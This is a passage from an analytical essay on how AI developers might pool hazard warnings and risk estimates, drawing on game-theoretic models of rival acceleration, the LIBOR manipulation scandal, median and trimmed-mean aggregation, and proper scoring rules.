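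There is better evidence that developers react to news of a rival's progress. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites this episode and agrees that public records can't show whether the Mythos warning had a similar effect. Finding out would require comparing what OpenAI did with the schedule it had before April.

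### How a true warning can speed up a rival

Ding's model has two rival developers. The first has just tested its AI system for a dangerous capability, and there is a 20% chance that the test produced verifiable evidence of a hazard. If the test did produce evidence, the developer can publish it as a warning or stay silent. The second developer sees whether there is a warning and then either keeps to its schedule or accelerates, for example by bringing forward a training run.

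The warning doesn't directly reveal how far the first developer's research has got, but the rival can guess, because hazard findings are more common in advanced projects. In Ding's numerical example, a developer is "advanced" if it has reached a milestone but the rival can still catch up. Of the developers with a hazard finding, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of those without one.

| Payoff, in arbitrary units | If the developer is advanced | If it is not |
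|---|---|---|
| Rival's commercial gain from accelerating | 10 | 0 |
| Rival's cost of accelerating, with no hazard | 3 | 3 |
| Rival's cost of accelerating, with a confirmed hazard | 6 | 6 |
| Developer's loss if the rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

A confirmed hazard makes accelerating less attractive to the rival because its costs include its share of any accident. After a warning, the rival gains from accelerating only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the developer is advanced, since 60% of 10 is 6. If warnings were a random sample of hazard findings, that chance would be 70% and the rival would accelerate. Ding's general condition is that a true warning can provoke pursuit if the share of advanced developers among all those with hazard findings is higher than the share at which the rival breaks even.

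Developers don't warn at random, though. Suppose a warning is worth 4 to the developer before subtracting the cost of preparing it, and that cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival never accelerated, a third of developers with a finding would warn, whether or not they were advanced, and the rival would then want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, only 8% of advanced developers would warn, compared with 25% of the others. Advanced developers would then send 44% of warnings, too few to make accelerating worthwhile.

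In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after 60.61% of warnings. An advanced developer therefore expects to lose 1.82 by warning, and warns only if preparing the warning costs less than 2.18, which is true of 18.18% of advanced developers. Developers that aren't advanced expect to lose only 0.61, and 28.28% of them warn. Exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced developers, so the rival is indifferent between accelerating and not accelerating.

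Given the same evidence, a developer for which a warning would cost 3 to prepare will publish the warning if its research is behind and withhold it if its research is ahead. Overall, developers leave 79% of hazard findings unpublished. A pool that relies on voluntary public warnings will tend to receive the fewest from the developers with the most advanced models.

### Why larger rewards can backfire

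One remedy is to reward developers for warning, perhaps with legal protection or money. In Ding's example, defenders act on each warning, which lowers the probability of an accident by three percentage points, while each acceleration raises that probability by four. Warnings therefore make an accident less likely only if the rival accelerates after fewer than 75% of them. The table starts with a developer that gets no outside reward. It warns only to reduce its own losses from an accident, so a warning is worth 0.75 to it.

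| Value of a warning to the developer | Warnings that provoke pursuit | Change in accident probability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 11% | −0.0202 |
| 2.475 | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| 4 | 61% | −0.0244 |
| 4.95 | 75% | 0 |
| 7 | 100% | +0.0767 |

A larger reward leads more advanced developers to warn, which gives the rival more reason to pursue them. The number of warnings and the share that provoke pursuit both rise in proportion to the reward, so the harm from pursuit grows with the square of the reward. When the reward is 7, each warning prevents three points of risk and causes four.

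These changes are small compared with the example's baseline accident probability of 3.6%, partly because most developers have no hazard to report. They would also be hard for a pool to notice. Between 0.75 and 4.95, the share of warnings from advanced developers stays at 60%, and every warning is still true. Someone who judged a reward scheme by the number and quality of warnings would think it was working well.

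Ding also proves that voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in this model when developers get no outside reward. A developer that warns only to avoid an accident will keep quiet if it expects the rival's reaction to make an accident more likely. Publicity removes this safeguard, because a developer that gains customers from a warning may publish it even when the overall effect is harmful.

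Altman's complaint therefore matters for safety even if Anthropic's warning was accurate. Serazio (2026) makes a similar complaint about extinction warnings in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without ties to big AI firms are just as worried. That is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but a sincere developer can still profit from a warning, and in Ding's model that profit causes the damage.

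### Adding a confidential channel

Suppose the developer can also warn defenders through a channel its rival cannot see. Ding assumes this channel reaches fewer defenders, so a report sent through it lowers the probability of an accident by two points instead of three and is worth 3.75 to the developer instead of 4.

An advanced developer now loses only 0.25 by warning confidentially instead of publicly. It would lose 3 if the rival accelerated in pursuit, so it will warn publicly only if the chance of that is at most 8.33% (0.25/3). If the rival accelerated more often, every advanced developer would switch to the confidential channel. The rival would then know that public warnings came from developers that weren't ahead, and would have no reason to pursue them.

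The rate of pursuit per public warning therefore falls from 60.61% to 8.33%. About a third of advanced developers with hazard findings now report them, as do about a third of the other developers with such findings. Two-thirds of the advanced developers that report still do so publicly. The reduction in accident probability grows from 0.0244 to 0.1593 percentage points.

This works only if public warnings and confidential reports earn the same outside reward. A public warning is worth 4, and 3.25 of that is the outside reward. Without it, a confidential report would be worth only 0.5, and nobody would use the confidential channel. A pool can offer legal protection for both kinds of report, but it can't publicize a confidential one.

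### When rivals doubt the warning

Everyone in Ding's model accepts that the hazard is real. Competitors couldn't be as certain after *Project Glasswing*, because Anthropic withheld the details of many unpatched flaws. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies two labs that may suspect each other of exaggerating. Each lab has a private warning system and decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

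Both labs can become trapped, setting their thresholds for action too high for fear of losing their place in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action. A lab can also undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a danger look worse. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of developers have a real hazard and always warn about it, while 20% of the other developers issue a convincing false alarm. A warning would then have a 56% chance of reflecting a real hazard. If better checks reduced the share of other developers who could pass off a false alarm to 2%, that chance would rise to 93%.

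With Ding's payoffs, the rival would keep to its schedule at 56% but accelerate at 93%. A warning the rival doubts also gives it little reason to believe that the developer is ahead. Making a warning more credible can therefore lead to both better precautions and more pursuit.

This conflict should be weaker when the rival has a similar model of its own, because it can then verify the hazard and has less catching up to do. OpenAI was probably in that position in April. Anthropic had estimated that another company would take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that, within a month, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Altman made his remark about marketing two days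 before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so a rival may publicly disparage a warning even when it is able to check the hazard.

### How far the other assumptions hold

Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured their equivalents for real developers. The direction of the effects also depends on some simplifications in the model.

A real developer has several rivals. If three rivals each had the same payoffs, and the losses they caused added up, each would accelerate after about 20% of warnings. The average number accelerating would still be 0.61, because advanced developers would stop issuing warnings if the average were higher. With large rewards, however, a warning could lead more than one rival to accelerate on average.

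The severity of the hazard also matters. If a confirmed hazard reduced the rival's payoff from accelerating by 4 instead of 3, warnings would provoke no pursuit. This suggests that publicising a danger is safer when rivals believe it would hurt them badly. But a more dangerous finding may also be a sign of more advanced research, and a developer with several findings can publish a mild one and withhold the worst. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) casts more doubt on fear as a restraint. In its winner-takes-all race, even a limited disaster does little to slow anyone down unless it changes the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to impose liability.

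*Information Hazards in AI Races* describes earlier work in which developers that learn they are far behind give up instead of speeding up, which lowers the risk. In Ding's model too, advanced developers would be more willing to warn if their lead were too large to close. The leading developers of 2026 seem too close together for that to happen often.

Ding's warnings contain no direct information about capabilities, while Anthropic published benchmark scores alongside its own warnings. A developer that wants to alert defenders without provoking rivals can leave out the scores.

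### Choosing the audience

A pool's three main options are to publish warnings, share them among its members, or have developers send them to a trusted intermediary that tells defenders what to do. The table roughly compares these options using Ding's example. It assumes that members-only and intermediary reports each bring two points of protection, and that the intermediary never leaks. Ding gives the figures for voluntary public warnings and for the combination of channels, and the rest follow from the same formulas.

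| Who receives the report | Change in accident probability, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The public, voluntarily | −0.024 |
| Pool members only, voluntarily | +0.011 |
| An intermediary only, voluntarily | −0.125 |
| The public or an intermediary, as the developer chooses | −0.159 |
| The public, compulsorily | +0.2 |
| An intermediary, compulsorily | −0.4 |

Members-only reporting does badly because the pool's other members are the reporting developer's rivals. They learn as much about its progress as they would from a public warning, while fewer defenders hear of the danger. They may also use what they learn to delay their own precautions. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, summarises a model in which greater transparency can make each developer wait to stop until it has proof that its rival has stopped. This happens at intermediate levels of trust, and goes away only when detection becomes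 very fast.

Members are the right audience for a warning when they must fix the problem and would learn little from the warning about the reporting firm's progress. The jailbreaks that firms exchange under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement fit this description fairly well, but a finding that a new model can break into power stations does not.

Compulsory publication is harmful in this example because the rival would know that warnings were no longer selective and would accelerate after every one. It would be beneficial if each warning prevented more than four points of risk. Publication makes most sense when many people have to act, such as when every company has to update its software within days.

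Public warnings can also cause political trouble for the developer. The White House urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that OpenAI met much less political resistance when it released a cyber model with comparable abilities in June. By then officials were also worried about Anthropic's newer models, so its warning may not explain the difference. Other developers might still decide it is safer to say little.

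An intermediary avoids most of these problems if it can keep a secret. Suppose developers must send it every hazard finding, and the rival accelerates whenever a finding leaks. A 10% chance of a leak would shrink the reduction in accident probability from 0.4 to 0.32 points, and a 50% chance would eliminate it. Rivals might also work out what has happened from the intermediary's advice. In a pool of six, if a warning omits the developer's name, each rival still has only five developers to suspect, and an urgent request to patch one kind of software could narrow the list further.

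The intermediary would need access to the developers' test records, because otherwise a developer could choose not to report. Ding recommends that an overseer hold confidential, compulsory evaluation logs so that it can compare published warnings with the findings developers withheld. An evaluator embedded in each company could do this. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that METR play a similar role by tracking companies' internal research.

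The biggest drawback of confidentiality is that the public can't scrutinize the warnings. Anthropic's estimate of 6 to 18 months was public, so anyone could see within a month that it looked too long. If only an intermediary had received it, defenders might have kept planning around it. An intermediary that depends on developers' goodwill may also withhold a warning that would embarrass one of them, and the people in danger would have no way to object. But a developer whose reports are published under its name has a reason to make them flattering, as banks did when LIBOR's administrators published their submissions.

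Publishing a warning after a delay can preserve much of the scrutiny. The developer would report to the intermediary at once, and the intermediary would publish the finding when defenders had fixed the problem or after a fixed period, such as 90 days, whichever came first. By then, readers could infer less from it about which developer was ahead. The deadline should be automatic, because a developer with a launch approaching could usually find a reason to extend it.

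Developers can also commit to a finding before they reveal it. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details that doesn't disclose them. When it releases the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. A pool could publish a hash of every confidential report on the day it arrived. But rivals could learn something from the number of hashes, so the pool should publish them on a fixed schedule and include dummy entries.

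## Choosing a rule for combining reports, with LIBOR as the test

To produce a single number, a pool needs a formula for combining its members' reports. Banks manipulated LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, even though its formula included the obvious precaution of ignoring the most extreme reports. The rate was calculated every working day, and contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on it.

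### How banks set LIBOR

LIBOR was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from each other. Each morning, every bank on a panel submitted an estimate of the rate at which it could borrow a reasonable sum from other banks just before 11:00 London time. The *Final Notice* (2012) on Barclays from the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, explains the process. The estimates were judgements rather than averages of what a bank had actually paid, and on some days a bank had no recent loan to go by.

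Until February 2011, the US dollar panel had 16 banks. Thomson Reuters collected their answers, discarded the four highest and the four lowest, and averaged the other eight, a method called a trimmed mean. Each bank's answer was also published the same day under the bank's name.

The panel banks held many contracts whose payments depended on LIBOR, so they made or lost money whenever it moved. In March 2006 a Barclays trader told a submitter (an employee who answered the LIBOR question) that his desk had about $80 billion of contracts resetting the next Monday. On three-month contracts of that size, a change of one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth about $2 million.

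### How far false answers can move the rate

Suppose the 16 banks' honest answers are 5.00%, 5.01%, 5.02% and so on up to 5.15%. The middle eight run from 5.04% to 5.11%, so LIBOR, their average, is 5.075%. If the bank at 5.15% answers 4.50% instead, the bank at 5.11% becomes one of the four highest and drops out of the average, and the bank at 5.03% enters it. LIBOR falls by (5.11 − 5.03)/8, or one basis point. An answer of 5.03% would have had the same effect, and no lower answer would have had a larger one.

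Trimming limits what one liar can achieve, but a discarded answer still affects the average because it changes which other answers count. The FSA quotes two Barclays traders who understood this and hoped that the bank's answer would be extreme enough to get "kicked out" of the average.

Several banks acting together can shift the combined rate much more than one bank can. In the table, the banks with the highest honest rates all answer 4.50%. The median is the middle answer or, in a panel of 16, the average of the middle two.

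| Banks answering 4.50% | Fall in simple mean, basis points | Fall in LIBOR's trimmed mean | Fall in median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 15.9 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 19.7 | 11.1 | 5 |
| 8 | 30.8 | 31.8 | 32.5 |

The LIBOR formula discards up to four falsely low answers. If five banks lie, one false answer enters the average, and the group can push LIBOR as low as it likes. Doing the same to a median would take half the panel.

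Small lies can also be profitable. On the Monday when the $80 billion of contracts reset, Barclays' submitter wrote that he was going for 4.90%, although he should have been posting 4.91%. If both figures fell within the middle eight, the lower submission reduced LIBOR by an eighth of a basis point, worth about $250,000 on those contracts. The economists Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman note that a bank could gain substantially from manipulating a rate by a fraction of a basis point.

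Stricter trimming, which discards more answers, isn't a reliable fix. *Libor rate manipulation & optimal design*, a theoretical paper, found that it makes the gap between the published rate and the true rate more variable. Whether stricter trimming or a different panel size helps overall depends heavily on how the banks' biases are distributed, which the designer is unlikely to know.

### Lying for profit and lying to look safe

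Traders wanted LIBOR higher or lower depending on which contracts they held that week. Between January 2005 and May 2009, Barclays' submitters received at least 173 requests about dollar LIBOR. The FSA compared 111 of these with what Barclays submitted. About 70% of the submissions fitted the request, 14% went against it, and the rest were unclear. Chance would produce some of those matches, but it is a less plausible explanation for the submitters' replies. One answered a request for low rates with "Done…for you big boy". Another admitted moving his answers by one or two basis points, while a third denied taking the requests into account.

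The traders also recruited other banks, as one would expect under a trimmed mean. One at Barclays spent weeks arranging a low setting of EURIBOR, the equivalent rate for euros, on 19 March 2007. He wrote afterwards that "the trick is you must not do this alone". The US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2012), found more than 2,000 instances of unlawful conduct at UBS. UBS colluded with at least four other banks over yen rates, and got at least five brokers to spread false information or otherwise influence other banks' answers. The CFTC concluded that UBS sometimes succeeded in manipulating yen LIBOR. One UBS trader planned to lower the bank's answers in "small drops" to avoid suspicion, according to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012) on UBS.

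The financial crisis gave banks a different reason to lie. From August 2007, a high answer published under a bank's name suggested that other banks were afraid to lend to it. On 29 November 2007, Barclays' submitter saw one-month dollars offered in the market at 5.60% and wanted to answer 5.50%, which would have been 20 basis points above the next-highest bank's answer. Managers expected bad press and overruled him, and Barclays answered 5.30%.

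That lie probably had no direct effect on LIBOR. At 5.30%, Barclays was level with the highest of the other banks, so the formula would have discarded its answer whether or not it lied. Trimming can't prevent this kind of lie, because the bank is worried about its own published number, not the average. A median couldn't have corrected the rate either if most of the panel was understating, as Barclays believed it was.

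UBS managers first told submitters to "err on the low side". After The Wall Street Journal questioned the banks' low answers in April 2008, the managers ordered submitters to keep UBS's answers in "the middle of the pack". The answers were there virtually every day from June 2008 until at least mid-2009. They stayed there even after UBS lost $7.59 billion in a single quarter, so they gave no information about the bank's condition.

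A developer afraid to report a high risk is in much the same position as Barclays was. Between September 2007 and December 2008, Barclays' three-month dollar LIBOR submissions were among the four highest, or tied with them, 89% of the time, and journalists asked what was wrong with the bank. Its actual borrowing costs may have been higher than its rivals', but it may also have suffered for being less dishonest than they were. In a pool that publishes named estimates, the developer that tests its models most thoroughly could look like the most dangerous one. It would then be tempted to look up the last round's reports and submit an estimate near the middle.

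A developer's stake in a release is more like a trader's position, because the developer can gain from a high or a low figure depending on whose model is being assessed. Keeping names confidential would ease the fear of looking dangerous, but A would still gain $400 million from its release.

### Fines and overturned convictions

Barclays settled first, in June 2012. PYMNTS's *Barclays settles Libor charges with record fines* reports that the bank paid $200 million to the CFTC and $160 million to the US Justice Department. It also paid £59.5 million to the FSA. That December, UBS agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to authorities in the US, the UK and Switzerland. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Understanding the Libor Scandal* puts the total for all banks at more than $9 billion.

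The cases against individuals were less successful. UK prosecutors won nine convictions, including those of the traders Tom Hayes, over LIBOR, and Carlo Palombo, over EURIBOR. Hayes received 14 years in prison, reduced to 11 on appeal, and Palombo received four. On 23 July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions.

The problem was the judges' instructions to the juries. At Hayes's trial, the judge said that if a submitter had given any thought to commercial advantage, the answer could not, as a matter of law, be honest. According to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), the rate at which a bank could borrow was a matter of opinion, and a submitter often had to choose from a range of defensible figures. An answer was false only if it was not the submitter's genuine opinion, which was for the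 jury to decide. Hayes admitted asking for figures within the range that suited his trades, but denied asking anyone to submit a rate they didn't believe.

The court did not find that the submissions were honest. It said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, and that a jury might treat a trader's influence as a sign that an answer was false. The ruling did not affect the banks' settlements. Prosecutors decided against a retrial, partly because both men had already served their sentences. The Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025, since updated) records that the Court of Appeal overturned six more convictions in October 2026. One of those six men had pleaded guilty, and eight of the nine convictions have now been overturned.

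Developers could choose a convenient figure even more easily than the banks could, since the same test logs can support a wide range of risk estimates. A pool could ask each developer for the lowest and highest figures it considers defensible, instead of a single estimate, and state in advance that its formula will use the midpoint. The developer could still shift both figures in its favor, but it could no longer report only the more convenient one and claim to be honest.

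### How the manipulation came to light

On 29 May 2008 The Wall Street Journal compared banks' LIBOR answers with the price of credit default swaps, a form of insurance against a borrower's default. Several banks claimed to be borrowing more cheaply than the price of insuring their debts implied. *Libor manipulation?* (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012) quotes the newspaper's admission that its "analysis doesn't prove that banks are lying". By August 2008 those researchers had a draft out that used statistical screens, which are tests for patterns that honest answers would be unlikely to produce. *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?* recounts that they found several such patterns.

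Under a trimmed mean, a bank that wants a lower LIBOR gains nothing by reporting a rate below the cut-off, which was 5.03% in the earlier example. If bigger lies are riskier, the bank will stop there, so false reports will bunch around the cut-offs, and this bunching is a sign of misreporting. The economists Connan Snider and Thomas Youle developed this idea in their work on whether LIBOR reflected banks' real borrowing costs. *LIBOR Economics* (2012) describes an early draft of that work.

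Screens are better at catching large, lasting distortions than small, occasional ones. On 15 February 2006 Barclays' three-month dollar submission dipped below LIBOR, and the next day it matched LIBOR again. The dip looks like noise unless one knows that a trader had asked for a low submission that day. Outsiders couldn't see the traders' messages or positions, and requests like this went on for about three years before the newspaper articles appeared.

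The banks' own checks did no better. UBS's internal auditors examined the relevant business five times without noticing the misconduct. The CFTC says UBS continued the conduct even after learning of the CFTC's investigation in October 2008, and that it came to light only after UBS began an internal inquiry at the CFTC's request in April 2010. The most damaging evidence was employees' messages to each other.

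In *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement*, Gandhi, Golez and colleagues (2018) examined LIBOR submissions from 2001 to 2012. They found signs of both motives, which were stronger at banks that regulators eventually punished. The signs disappeared at every bank after the investigations began in 2010. They attribute this to the threat of penalties and lost reputation. That is plausible, but banks that knew they were being watched may also have learned to hide misreporting better.

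A pool could screen for risk estimates that follow the launch calendar. Unlike LIBOR's early critics, it would know roughly when each developer stood to gain from misreporting. But with perhaps a dozen assessments a year, it would take a long time to tell a pattern from a coincidence.

### What the reforms fixed

In July 2012 the UK government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior FSA official, to review LIBOR, and by October it had accepted his ten-point plan in full. LIBOR got a new administrator and came under formal regulation. Manipulating it became a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison, according to the FCA, the FSA's successor. The number of separate rates, one for each combination of currency and loan length, fell from 150 to 35.

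Wheatley also recommended keeping each bank's answer private for three months. The delay was meant to reduce banks' motive to look healthy, which trimming had not addressed, since a three-month-old answer shows little about whether a bank is in trouble today. It did not stop traders from profiting from the average, but it may have made collusion harder, because a trader who had paid for a false answer at another bank could no longer check that afternoon whether the bank had given it. Outsiders also had to wait three months to run their screens.

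Another reform was to base submissions on real transactions. The CFTC ordered UBS to give its own borrowing the greatest weight in its submissions. But a bank might have no transactions to use. In late 2007, lending in London for longer than overnight almost stopped, so there was little evidence of what banks were paying when people most wanted to know.

Regulators gave up on LIBOR. LexisNexis' *UKSC* (2025) notes that all LIBOR settings had ended by 2024, although EURIBOR survives. In the US the main replacement is SOFR, which is based on overnight loans secured by government bonds. That market is so large that moving the rate takes a lot of money, whereas a LIBOR submitter only had to submit a different number. But because the loans are secured, SOFR contains hardly any information about how likely banks are to fail. The reformers got a number they could trust partly by measuring something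 easier. A pool does the same when it replaces the probability of a catastrophe with a model's success rate on a fixed set of simulated attacks.

Another option was to keep the survey and try to give banks an incentive to report honestly. Coulter, Shapiro and Zimmerman proposed a mechanism of this kind for setting LIBOR. *Libor rate manipulation & optimal design* supports a simpler addition, an audit of what banks actually paid to borrow.

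### Means and medians in the three-developer pool

In the running example, A, B and C honestly estimate the risk of A's release at 6%, 4% and 7%, and A must delay if the combined figure exceeds 5%. With three reports, a trimmed mean that drops the highest and the lowest equals the median. The table compares the median with the simple mean, first for that release and then for two others.

| Situation | Reports from A, B and C | Mean | Median |
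|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6, 4, 7 | 5.67%, delay | 6%, delay |
| A understates a little | 5, 4, 7 | 5.33%, delay | 5%, release |
| A understates more | 3.9, 4, 7 | 4.97%, release | 4%, release |
| Safer model, everyone honest | 3, 2, 4 | 3%, release | 3%, release |
| Safer model, B exaggerates | 3, 10, 4 | 5.67%, delay | 4%, release |
| Only C has found a serious flaw | 3, 4, 40 | 15.67%, delay | 4%, release |

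Under the median, B alone can't block the safer model. Under the mean, any developer that wants a delay can force one by reporting more than 15%, whatever the others report. But A can still change the outcome under the median, and with a smaller lie, since it has to lower its report only from 6% to 5%, compared with 4% under the mean.

The median has a reputation for encouraging honesty, which it deserves when each participant just wants the group's figure to be as close as possible to its own estimate. B, whose estimate is 4%, could then lower the mean from 5.67% to 4.33% by reporting zero, but no false report would bring the median closer to 4%. A developer with a stake in a release, such as A, instead wants any figure that lets it launch. When the pool compares the median with a limit, each report is in effect a vote for or against the release.

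This protection depends on how many developers are lying. Suppose again that the true risk is 6% and that honest estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If all three developers are honest, the median leads to a mistaken release 23% of the time, slightly more often than the mean (19%), because the median discards information. If A always reports zero and the others stay honest, the mean leads to a mistaken release 86% of the time and the median 52%.

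The median is therefore a sensible choice when only one of three members lies. The pool in the example has a worse problem, because B and C both gain when A is delayed. If both report whatever suits them, the median blocks every model A builds, however safe. When all three have launches ready, it approves everything. In a pool of direct competitors, a majority will often want the same outcome, and then the choice between mean and median hardly matters. Adding members who have no stake in the release would help more than changing the formula.

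The last row of the table shows my main worry about trimming. Banks on the LIBOR panel were all borrowing in roughly the same market, so an answer far from the rest was suspicious. In a pool of AI developers, one may have run a test that nobody else thought of. C's 40% could be an attempt to sabotage A or the only correct estimate, and the median treats both cases the same way. A developer that submits an extreme report should instead have to show its evidence, and the release should wait a fixed number of days while someone neutral reviews it.

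### Where the comparison with LIBOR breaks down

Banks borrowed money, at least in normal times, so an auditor could compare a bank's LIBOR submission with its actual loans. A journalist could compare it with the price of insuring the bank's debts. Neither check is available for a developer's reported risk of 3.9%, because developers don't trade catastrophe risk in a market. Premiums for insuring AI companies would be a poor substitute, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns, and its prices would largely leave out the disasters that matter most to a pool.

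A pool of AI developers also can't fully copy the replacement of LIBOR. Regulators could switch to SOFR because most contracts only needed a trustworthy interest rate, not necessarily the one LIBOR had tried to measure. A pool can switch to test results, but it still has to decide whether a model that passes 30% of simulated attacks is safe to release.

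## Paying for accurate forecasts with scoring rules

A median limits how far one false report can move the pool's figure, but it gives no developer a reason to report truthfully. The pool might create that reason by waiting to see what happens and then paying each developer according to how good its forecast was, using a formula called a scoring rule. The rule is proper if a forecaster who cares only about the payment expects to earn the most by reporting the probability it believes.

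The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces it to Glenn Brier, who proposed the quadratic rule in 1950. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses Brier's rule and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one.

### Why honesty earns the most

Paying forecasters in proportion to how close their reports are to the outcome wouldn't work. If a catastrophe counts as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, a forecaster who believes the risk is 6% and reports r expects to miss by 0.06(1 − r) + 0.94r, or 0.06 + 0.88r, which is smallest when r is zero. Anyone with an estimate below 50% would report no risk.

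The quadratic rule uses the square of the miss. If x is the outcome, it pays K[1 − (r − x)²], where K sets the scale of the payments. A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects to earn

K[1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²] = K[1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²].

Only the last term depends on the report r, and it is zero when r equals p. A developer therefore gets the highest expected payment by reporting honestly, and misreporting reduces that payment by K times the square of the difference between r and p.

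The logarithmic rule pays K times the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, plus a constant. Without the constant, the expected payment is K[p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)]. This rises with r until r reaches p and then falls, so the forecaster again does best by reporting p. This rule penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a very low probability to something that then happens, and the penalty for reporting zero before a catastrophe is infinite.

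### Adding a $400 million stake

In the three-developer example, A believes the risk is 6%. Reporting 4% would bring the mean down to the 5% limit, which would allow the release and gain A $400 million. Suppose for now that everyone will eventually learn whether the release would have caused a catastrophe, even if the pool delays it.

Under the quadratic rule, the lie costs A 0.0004K (0.02² × K), so K has to be $1 trillion for the cost to reach $400 million. Under the logarithmic rule, the lie costs about 0.0045K, from [0.06 ln(0.06/0.04) + 0.94 ln(0.94/0.96)] × K, so K has to be about $88 billion.

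The logarithmic rule saves less than it appears to, because K measures something different in each formula. Under either rule, lying earns A about $2 billion extra if there is no catastrophe and costs it $36 billion to $38 billion if there is one. A proper rule designed around the 5% limit could reduce that loss, but not below about $19 billion, because it must also leave a forecaster who believes the risk is 4% willing to report 4%.

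Small lies are the hardest to deter. The expected payment is highest for an honest report, but it changes smoothly, so a small lie lowers it very little. Halving a lie cuts the quadratic penalty to a quarter, but A still gains $400 million if the smaller lie is big enough to secure the release.

| A's honest estimate, if it reports 4% | Quadratic scale needed | Logarithmic scale needed |
|---|---|---|
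| 10% | $111 billion | $12 billion |
| 6% | $1 trillion | $88 billion |
| 5% | $4 trillion | $331 billion |
| 4.1% | $400 trillion | $31 trillion |

With a more realistic scale of $1 billion, the quadratic rule would deter only lies of more than 63 percentage points.

### Cancelling the stake

The pool could cancel A's stake instead of trying to outweigh it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) combines a scoring rule with a payment that offsets whatever the forecaster gains or loses from the decision. In the example, the pool would pay A $400 million whenever it delayed A's release. A would then be equally well off either way, and even a small reward for accuracy would make honesty its best choice. The pool would also pay B $150 million and C $200 million whenever the release went ahead. Each decision would therefore cost the pool $350 million to $400 million,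 which is expensive but conceivable.

The pool has to know the stakes, though. If A's stakes could be anywhere from $350 million to $450 million and the pool pays $350 million, A may still gain $100 million by lying. Deterring a two-point lie would then take a quadratic scoring rule with a scale of $250 billion. Boutilier takes some comfort that the remaining lies will tend to occur close to the limit, where the decision maker has little preference between the options. The pool can also concentrate the penalties there.

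Developer A would have an incentive to exaggerate the value of its launch. Worse, a developer that collects $400 million for each delay could profit by building models too dangerous to release. The pool could charge developers for changing its decision instead of paying them for delays, but the size of the charge would still depend on someone's stake in the decision.

Boutilier concludes that a decision maker should consult experts whose interests match its own, whose stakes are small, or whom it can compel to take part. A pool without legal powers can't rely on A to meet any of these conditions.

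### When a delay hides the answer

Boutilier's running example is a mayor who asks for a weather forecast before choosing between a park and a banquet hall. It will rain or stay dry whatever the mayor decides. But if a pool delays A's model, nobody finds out what the release would have done.

This gives A another reason to lie. If A honestly reports 6%, the release is delayed and the forecast is never scored, but if A falsely reports 4%, the release goes ahead and A earns a quadratic score that averages 94% of K. A pool that offered $10 million for accuracy would add about $9.4 million to A's gain from lying. Fines for inaccuracy would instead encourage developers to overstate risk, since they can avoid a fine by reporting enough risk to stop the release. B could report 10%, get the delay it wants, and never have its figure tested.

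Forecasters with no stake in a decision may still lie to steer it toward the option whose forecast earns them the most. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks likelier to make a profit. It pays experts for improving on the current forecasts, which give solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. One expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only a third. If she says so, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and pays her for correcting the solar forecast.

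The standard remedy is to make some decisions at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a decision market (a market in forecasts of what each option would lead to) can strictly reward honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker divides each score by the probability it gave to the option it took. If the pool went against its rule's recommendation 1% of the time, the score for a forecast settled by one of those rare releases would be multiplied by 100. As the random decisions become rarer, the largest possible payment grows without limit.

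For catastrophic risks, this would mean occasionally releasing a model that the pool considers too dangerous, just to grade forecasts, and nobody should agree to that. Random choice also wouldn't remove A's stake in the decision, since A could still raise the chance of release from 1% to 99% by lying. It is easier to defend for small, reversible decisions, such as which of two safeguards to try first in a limited trial.

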